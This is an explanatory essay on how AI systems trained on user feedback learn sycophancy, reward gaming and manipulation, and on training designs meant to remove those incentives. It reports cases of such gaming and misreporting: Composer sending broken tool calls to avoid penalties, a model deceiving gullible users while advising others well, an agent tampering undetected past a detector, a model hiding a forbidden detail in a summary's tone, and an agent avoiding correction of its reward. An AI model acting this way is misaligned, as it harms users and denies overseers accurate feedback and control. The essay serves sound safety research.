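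The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a discussion in which Sutton questioned whether strict control over the goals of AI systems is essential or even advisable, and asked who should have the authority to set those goals. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton suggests that people may be treating AIs as a threatening "other" before such AIs exist. Someone who agrees with him may worry less about losing control. But a pupil who wants to learn Spanish can still object if the tutor deceives her, and Sutton's public answers don't explain why an agent wouldn't manipulate her reactions.

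### Which agents the argument fits

Byrnes directs the argument at future agents that learn mostly through reinforcement. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that a language model gets nearly all its abilities from imitating human text. He roughly guesses that an untrained model would have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof, and that imitation might raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Since people who act kindly in ordinary text usually aren't planning a betrayal, Byrnes thinks the niceness of language models at the time was some evidence of how they would behave in other situations.

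The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on how one measures the change. In powers of ten, imitation accounts for almost all of it, but a user would mainly notice the rise from 1% to 30%. Byrnes expects the protection to weaken as reinforcement learning plays a larger part. He also thinks that training on human feedback can't distinguish an agent that is nice from one that is nice only until it has a better option, since both get the same score.

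### What the animals can and can't tell us

The animal experiments mostly bear on premises 2 and 4. On premise 2, the pigeons that gave up food for a jackpot light show that an attractive signal can draw a learner away from the benefit. The gamblers who mistook disguised losses for wins show that a false signal can do the same. In both cases, though, someone other than the learner had arranged the mismatch between signal and benefit.

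The best evidence on premise 4 is that rats worked for a food cue after the food had come to repel them. The experiment with the noise and the tone also fits Byrnes's account of the button, because rats worked for the noise only if it had come before something they already valued. But the rats' attachment to a cue was partial and varied between animals, and the pigeons' preference reversed when choosing took longer. This suggests that a signal can become one goal among several, but the button case requires it to displace the others.

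Premise 3 gets little support, because the animals rarely controlled how the signal was paired with food. A pigeon could choose the key with the jackpot light but couldn't switch the light on. The nearest thing to a delusion box is a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, which Hibbard cites in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. The rats repeatedly pressed a lever that sent electric current into their own brains. This shows that an animal will use a direct route to reward if it has one. But Olds and Milner implanted the electrodes and connected the lever, so the rats didn't have to discover that such a route was possible.

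The experiments provide almost no evidence on premise 5. The researcher corrects the rat's behaviour by stopping the food, whether or not the rat likes it, and nothing the rat does changes the researcher's plan. Evidence about people is more useful. The virtual dog's trainers judged it against its past behaviour, so a learner can shift the standard by which people correct it. That dog could not exploit this because its moves were scripted.

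## What trained AI systems have done with user feedback

The virtual dog couldn't act on its trainers' changing standards, but a chatbot trained on people's reactions can act on whatever it has learned about them. Companies and researchers have now trained several language models this way. Their results could show three different things:

- A flawed reward shaped the model's behaviour, so that it flatters everyone because flattery scored well.
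- The model treats particular people differently because their approval is easier to win.
- The model deliberately plans to control the feedback channel.

Trial and error can teach a model to flatter users, and even to flatter only gullible ones, without any planning. Evidence of planning therefore has to come from something besides the behaviour, such as the model's written reasoning.

### The GPT-4o update

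In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

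Adding a new reward signal can make training favour flattery even if the old signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the honest answer still scores 0.05 points higher overall. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points higher, and training starts to favour it.

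The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was a weak check on a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI judged such trials partly by the same kind of rating. Flattery that earned good ratings in training would also earn them in the trial.

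OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday. The company said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over problems like deception or personality even if users' ratings are good.

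This is the best-known case of a flawed reward shaping a product. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Its account gives no sign that the model singled out particular users or planned anything, and OpenAI corrected the problem within days.

### A chatbot that kept saying goodbye

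Meta's experiment with hearts isolates the cause better, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Messages containing "bye" | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
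| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Even the highest weight raised the rate from about 1 heart per 1,000 messages to 1.28. The estimate for the middle version is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user sent gibberish several times, it said goodbye after each message. In another example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the reply predicted to be more likely to receive a heart was that it had been nice chatting and the user should have a wonderful day. The farewells came from the training data, in which messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

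In the original conversations, a satisfied user was usually about to leave, so the chatbot said goodbye and the user sent a heart. The farewell probably did little to cause the satisfaction, but the reward model still scored it highly, and training then led the chatbot to say goodbye even when users weren't satisfied. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so a warm but wrong answer could score well.

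Han and colleagues did not show how many of the extra hearts came from farewells. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a more cheerful tone may have mattered more than farewells did. The experiment is clear evidence that a flawed reward shaped the chatbot's behaviour, but the researchers did not test whether it treated some users differently.

### What Meta learned about reactions

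A later report from Meta found the same problem with thumbs-up ratings. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main reward came from a model trained on paid annotators' choices between answers. The researchers also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

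- People seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and wait for the final answer, so the reward model came to prefer long answers to questions.
- People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging pleasantries.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the reward model could score the type of conversation and ignore the quality of the answer.
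- The reward model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Meta still used two of the predictions, whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue, to help choose example answers for training. This method optimizes less strongly against a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

Even the annotator-based reward failed when Meta optimized for it too strongly. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal test conversations, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with real users, use per active user fell by 2.9%, after rising by 18.2% with version 11. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta then set a limit of 65% on how often the reward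 model should score a new version above its predecessor.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement, so the method mostly achieved its goal. Meta noticed the failure of version 12 because people used it less. A version that kept people talking by flattering them would have passed the same test.

Some habits that grow during training don't come from the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the increase to the chatbot's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

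### A coding model retrained every five hours

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that models improved after training on a fixed set of real conversations, and predicts larger gains for a deployed model that keeps learning from its users. By March 2026, the company Cursor was using continued learning from users to train Composer, a model that writes and edits code. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and tests it, and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

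In a comparison test with real users, Composer's code survived in their projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Code survival is fairly close to the intended outcome, since people tend to delete code that doesn't work.

Composer also found two ways to avoid low rewards. It reads files and runs commands by sending correctly formatted requests, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to send one on tasks it would probably fail, and the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and asking a question avoided a possible penalty. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

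The broken calls are the closest any of these products came to interfering with the feedback channel, because they kept negative feedback out of the training data. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did this "deliberately", but trial and error could explain it. Each penalty for a failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely, so responses that never receive a penalty, such as broken calls, become more likely. The behaviour alone doesn't show that Composer understood how Cursor collected its data.

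Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, and that each trick reveals a flaw that developers can fix. This is convincing for code, because a user who asked for an edit notices when none arrives, but less so for flattery, because a flattered user may see no problem to report.

Reactions can also be a good guide to what people want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a model asked non-experts what they wanted and received less reward when they answered a larger share of its questions with "don't care". As training reduced this share, a separate score for how well the result matched the user's intentions rose. A user who says "don't care" is judging whether a question was worth asking, which is easier than judging whether an answer is true.

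### Singling out the gullible

These products learned habits that they seem to have applied fairly broadly. An earlier experiment, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, shows that a model can also learn to treat some people differently. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round it talked to simulated users, another language model rated its answers as those users would, and the algorithm reinforced the best-rated conversations and discouraged the worst-rated. They tried four settings:

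| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or gambling | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | To say that the booking had worked, or to discourage the user from making it |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
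| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in another family of models, Google's Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In this first version, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered that unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so they reran the therapy setting with as few as 2% of users easy to win over. A short background description presented each of these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and each of the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gullible users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers changed only the character traits in one person's description, the advice changed too. The model also learned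 to treat the two groups differently when their descriptions differed in ways other than gullibility.

A small minority is enough because targeting costs the model nothing with everyone else. Let g be the extra reward from encouraging a gullible user, and c the reward lost by encouraging anyone else. If the model treats everyone alike, encouragement pays only when

0.02 × g > 0.98 × c

so g has to be more than 49 times as large as c. If the model can tell the groups apart, encouragement pays with gullible users whenever g is above 0. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has plenty of information to tell people apart.

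### What filtering achieved

As one of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to stop the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

GPT-4o-mini, a stronger language model, also acted as a judge that removed harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather, which the judge was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most harmful answers,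 but the model could still learn to be harmful from the borderline ones that passed.

Ordinary tests, which rarely include the kind of user the model has learned to exploit, also missed much of the behaviour. Models trained on easily won approval often did no worse than the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. In the therapy setting, the difference from the original model disappeared when only 2% of users were gullible.

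### How real users rate such answers

The simulated users may have been easier to please than real people, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their setting for harmful advice was unrealistic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines real users' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to let Claude make value judgements or personal decisions for them. Such conversations are uncommon. In a sample of 1.5 million, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs.

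In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these kinds of harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more positive ratings than average. Users who seemed to have been led astray by acting on Claude's advice or accepting its value judgements gave far fewer, often because they regretted it. People can give a low rating for a mistake only if they notice it, and someone with a false belief usually hasn't.

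These ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. But they do show that some real users give approval similar to what Williams and colleagues simulated.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, they generated 32 answers and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected answers were harmful about as often as the generated answers overall. The reward model therefore didn't filter out harmful answers, though it didn't strongly favour them either, as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might.

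Users can also fake their reactions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone.

### Sycophancy in current models

Chatbots are still sycophantic, but training on human reactions may not be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any training on human feedback, and another that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. Human preferences do seem to contribute, because in one of Anthropic's datasets, agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The paper also cites a test of 11 models on moral conflicts. In 48% of cases, the models sided with whichever party the user represented.

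*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that chatbots were flattering and agreeable on average across 30 tasks, as rated by another language model, but found no substantial upward trend in sycophancy. At least by these measures, the industry's increasing use of feedback has therefore not made the problem steadily worse.

Models also differ greatly in how often they push people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested assistants whose goal was hidden from the customer. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed customers in about 1 to 2% of cases in all five conditions, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 8% of cases in one condition and 89% in another. These tests measure finished models, so they can't show whether a model learned to push from users' reactions.

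### Signs of planning

| Case | Did a flawed reward shape behaviour? | Did the model target particular people? | Is there evidence of planning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Probably | No evidence | None |
| Chatbot trained on hearts | Yes | Not tested | None |
| Meta's version 12 | Yes | No evidence | None |
| Composer | Yes | No evidence | Only the behaviour itself |
| Williams and colleagues' models | Yes | Yes, among simulated users | Some, in written reasoning |

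Williams and colleagues looked for planning by letting one of their therapy models write out its reasoning, hidden from users, before it answered. With gullible users, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for them, sometimes by misreading their situation. It quite often expressed willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their own good. In rare cases it stated a harmful motive without this justification. The researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning, so the change in its reasoning was a side effect of training on approval.

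This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. A language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its answer, and the researchers say they can't draw firm conclusions from it. The justifications might be excuses for a habit that training had already formed. The model also had little opportunity to learn long-term strategies, because its training conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In trials with up to ten exchanges, training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm.

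The researchers found what they call feedback gaming, or exploiting weaknesses in how people give feedback. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, in which an agent changes the source of the feedback more deeply, for example by altering what people value. Both are forms of feedback manipulation, but the researchers' models showed only gaming. In work that did not study users' reactions, the evaluator METR reported in August 2026 on agents in an OpenAI evaluation. The agents' main goal seemed to be finding out how they were scored.

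## Designs that weaken the incentive to manipulate

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor corrected their models by changing the training after someone noticed bad behaviour. This works for faults that people can see, but a flattered user doesn't see a problem to report, and an agent might learn to hide its manipulation. Researchers have therefore looked for designs in which manipulation brings the agent no reward, even if nobody notices it. Each design protects some parts of the feedback channel but leaves others open to manipulation.

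### Asking after the outcome is known

Designers can make a human reaction's value as reward depend on whether later results support it, much as a click keeps its value for a rat only if food keeps following it. For example, if the Spanish tutor's pupil takes a test before she rates her lessons, the tutor's false praise will do less to raise the rating.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on chatbots that give advice. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of the chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. RLHS instead has a language model simulate the purchase and its result before the rating.

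In each chat there were three products, with a price and eight features each. Only the chatbot could see the full list. A larger language model played the customer, who asked questions and then bought one product or none. The researchers measured the customer's actual benefit as

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

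For example, a customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable television cost $800 got a benefit of 0.8.

When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily but the average benefit fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, though neither did. When it trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and benefit both rose. The results were similar for restaurant and course recommendations. In a study with real participants, people who used the chatbot trained on the later ratings also made better choices and were more satisfied than those who used the one trained on immediate ratings.

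This method protects the link between what people believe and how they react. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no reason to lie, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulation. But it is much harder to simulate whether a pupil will be able to hold a conversation in a year than whether a television has 8K resolution. A later outcome also helps only if the agent can't fake it. If the tutor can doctor the exam report, showing it to the pupil before she rates the tutor gives the tutor more reason to doctor it.

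### A reward the agent can't steer

If designers keep correcting a reward while the agent is working, as Silver and Sutton propose, the agent has a chance to influence what its reward becomes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. The answer becomes the child's reward function. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because becoming a doctor is harder.

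A learning process, in their sense, is a rule that turns everything the agent has experienced into probabilities for different reward functions. It is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function that it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but a process can be unriggable and still open to influence:

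| What the parents would answer | Does it matter which parent the child asks? | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The same career, banker or doctor with equal probability | No | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor with equal probability, each parent independently | Not on average, but it does whenever they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother banker, the father doctor | Yes | Riggable |

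Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. The process is still unriggable because the chance of a reward for a white win remains 50%.

Riggable processes also give an agent reasons to avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid where it could ask either of two parents whether to be a banker or a doctor. The banker reward function gave 10 for taking some money, the doctor reward function rewarded fetching a stethoscope, and each step subtracted 0.1. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, its reward function stayed half banker and half doctor,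 so taking the money counted as ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, which either parent would have given it, the agent earned −0.1, when fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. A tutor whose reward was open to correction could similarly learn to avoid the tests that would correct that reward.

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what people would have said under different circumstances. An agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. The reward could instead be what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, and a forged note would be no evidence of that. Designers could base the tutor's reward on the ratings pupils would have given after a fixed, ordinary course. On the grid, an agent with a rule of this kind fetched the stethoscope.

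This protects the step in which new feedback changes the reward model, but it reduces flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which people can modify while the agent runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Silver and Sutton rely on people to correct the reward as they go, which is hard to combine with this protection.

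### Judging plans by today's reward

An agent could also change the reward model directly. Everitt and colleagues study this with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. For the tutor, two of the paths are

- act → pupil's progress → reward
- act → reward model → reward

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive.

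The second path makes tampering worthwhile. To remove it, the agent can judge every plan by the reward function it has at the time of planning, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the next states of the world, r₀ the present reward function, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the later ones:

- an ordinary agent maximises r₁(s₁) + r₂(s₂) + r₃(s₃) + …
- the modified agent maximises r₀(s₁) + r₀(s₂) + r₀(s₃) + …

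Suppose the tutor could rewrite its scoring program so that every lesson scored 100. The current program would still give a low score to a future full of bored pupils, so the modified tutor would gain nothing from the rewrite.

The agent might, however, protect its current reward function from people who want to correct it. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The mistake is corrected if the agent passes the user's square. The agent can also change its reward function by standing on certain other squares.

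| Agent | Best behaviour by its own standard |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects both |
| Uses its present reward function and takes later changes into account | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The last agent plans as if its present reward function will govern everything it does later, even though this may be false. It therefore has no reason to cause or prevent a correction, but it also can't prepare for a foreseeable one. The guarantee against these incentives requires, among other things, that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, people inspect the reward function to decide whether to trust the agent.

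The design protects the reward model but not the steps that produced it. If today's reward model gives a high score to smiles produced by flattery, a future full of them will still score very highly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that designers still have to specify a good reward.

### Asking about one act while doing another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can corrupt the feedback it learns from. That feedback is approval, a score the supervisor gives an action after taking its long-term consequences into account. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the scored action.

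Suppose teaching deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. The tutor currently does each half the time. If it gets feedback on the act it has just carried out, teaching scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever act the question was about:

- average score for teaching: 1 + ½ × 10 = 6
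- average score for tampering: 0 + ½ × 10 = 5

Teaching is ahead by 1, as it would be if nobody could tamper. Uesato and colleagues prove that one version of the method gives the same average update as honest feedback would, provided tampering shifts the scores for all acts by the same amount.

One such design was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks.

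| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the act it carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| A reward it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is probably about the rate of accidental tampering. Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that learned from approval of its own acts tampered when it came across a block on its way to the apples, but it had no incentive to seek one out. Decoupling then removed most of the remaining tampering. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12% of episodes.

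The penalty failed even though the detector caught every episode with tampering when the researchers tested it on an ordinary agent it had not been trained on. The agent that trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval protects the sensor and the stored score, but it doesn't work against acts that raise the score for acts of the same kind, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing. For example, a tutor that convinces its pupil that compliments are good teaching will get higher scores whenever it asks about compliments. The supervisor also has to judge acts that never took place. This was easy in the experiment because a network trained on the true reward supplied the approval.

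### Planning no further than people can follow

A more recent design from Google DeepMind applies approval to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning lets a late reward strengthen early acts. An agent can therefore learn a first step whose only use is to make cheating possible later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on

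reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer looks ahead and approves steps that seem useful for what comes later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer. In effect, the agent treats approval as advice about the next step, which is close to Ho and colleagues' view of praise as communication. A tutor trained this way would have no reason to hold back in early lessons to earn praise for improving, because praise in the tenth week couldn't make up for a poor score on the first lesson.

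The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tests:

- A language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests followed by bad code. With MONA it got lower scores on its own tests, but its code did better on tests that it had not written.
- A language model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. It was not supposed to use one detail, which would have improved its score, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the detail through the tone of the summary. With MONA, the detail had no effect on its decisions.
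- A simulated agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

In each test, both methods used the same feedback, and nobody had to detect the cheating. This is good evidence that MONA removes the incentive for cheats that take several steps, though the two tests with language models had only two steps each.

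MONA does nothing to prevent manipulation that takes a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. The method also limits what an agent can discover. In 2016 AlphaGo played a Go move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think this limit is worth accepting mainly for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

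Farquhar and colleagues' advice conflicts with that of Liang and colleagues, because MONA requires approval that doesn't depend on what actually happens, and hindsight ratings do. In a further loan test, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The cheating came back, because the agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy. But the shopping experiment shows how bad foresight can be when the person predicting the outcome is also the one receiving the advice.

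Whether to base reward on hindsight or on an independent opinion of the agent's plans probably depends on what the agent can influence. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution, so hindsight is a reliable check on what it tells a customer. If an AI tutor can influence the exam, an independent teacher's opinion of each lesson plan may be safer than the exam result.

### Reactions as evidence

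All these designs still reward the agent for a score. In a more radical proposal, the agent pursues what the person really wants, which it can't observe, and treats the person's reactions as clues to it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. One version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016.

Suppose the tutor gives a 50% probability to the idea that its explanations work for a particular pupil. If they do, she smiles after 80% of them, and if they don't, after 20%. One smile after an explanation raises the probability to

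0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the tutor flatters her instead, she smiles 90% of the time in either case, so the probability stays at 0.5. The tutor earns no reward and learns nothing from the smile. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for the previous designs, such an agent has no reason to influence people's feedback except to make it more informative. In principle, this protects every link between the person's real benefit and the reward. It would also address the problem of the agent that refused to ask its parents, because an agent that wants to know the right goal has a reason to ask.

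The main objection is that designers have to supply the percentages, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn from experience how reactions relate to it. Interaction-grounded learning had the same difficulty. Designers often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this doesn't describe people whom the agent has manipulated. If the designers overlook flattery and apply the 80% and 20% to every smile, the tutor will treat a flattered pupil's smiles as evidence that she understands.

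Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent that values information might get it by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user. They add that it might ignore a correction it judges uninformative, which is a serious fault if the designers' assumptions are wrong and the correction is right. Uesato and colleagues point out that the approach needs accurate estimates of the agent's uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks.

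### Rewarding what the agent thinks

Another way to avoid relying on a corrupted sensor is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs, an idea Everitt and colleagues develop from a proposal by Hibbard. Suppose the tutor puts a synthetic smile into the video feed. The picture shows a happy pupil, but the world model the tutor uses for planning should still represent a bored one, so a reward based on that model would be low. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, because otherwise the agent can gain reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

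Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* gives a broader reason to look inside the agent. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, as almost all rewards in the field do. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying in practice penalizes only getting caught, so training teaches the agent that undetected lies are good. Byrnes expects this to lead eventually to agents that pretend to cooperate while they wait for an opportunity.

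A non-behaviorist reward depends partly on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes believes the human brain has several, including one he calls Approval Reward. People find it rewarding when a friend or an idol admires them. They also get a fainter reward, perhaps thousands of times a day, from imagining how that person would see them, and Byrnes considers this the source of pride. Someone who takes pride in being honest may therefore stay honest when nobody is watching. An AI tutor with a similar reward would lose some reward as soon as it considered deceiving the pupil, even if she could never find out.

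The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because the effect depends on whose approval the agent imagines and what it thinks those people admire. In one of Byrnes's examples, a person feels proud while mocking a stranger's jeans because friends would approve. Byrnes also offers no algorithm. He presents these ideas as ways of thinking about the problem and says he doesn't have all the answers.

To build such a reward, designers would have to read an agent's thoughts reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a change in priorities at Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models. The team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. One reason is that newer models do more of their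 reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and use such monitors.

Such a tool would need to be more robust to serve as a reward than to monitor a model. Training would push the model toward internal states that the tool misreads, much as the apple-collecting agent learned movements that its detector missed. A tool could therefore be useful for checking a finished model and still fail as part of the reward.

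### When what people want changes

Most of these designs assume that the person wants something definite and that the agent only has to find out what it is. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, how the person judges the agent's actions can change, and the agent can cause the change.

In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates later ones +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, three recommendations earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Bob's later approval is sincere, so interpreting his reactions more accurately doesn't help.

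Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count:

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Objections along the way don't count at all |
| Those the person has at the start | The agent may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
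| Those the person would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help people develop better ones, and harmful influence is still possible |
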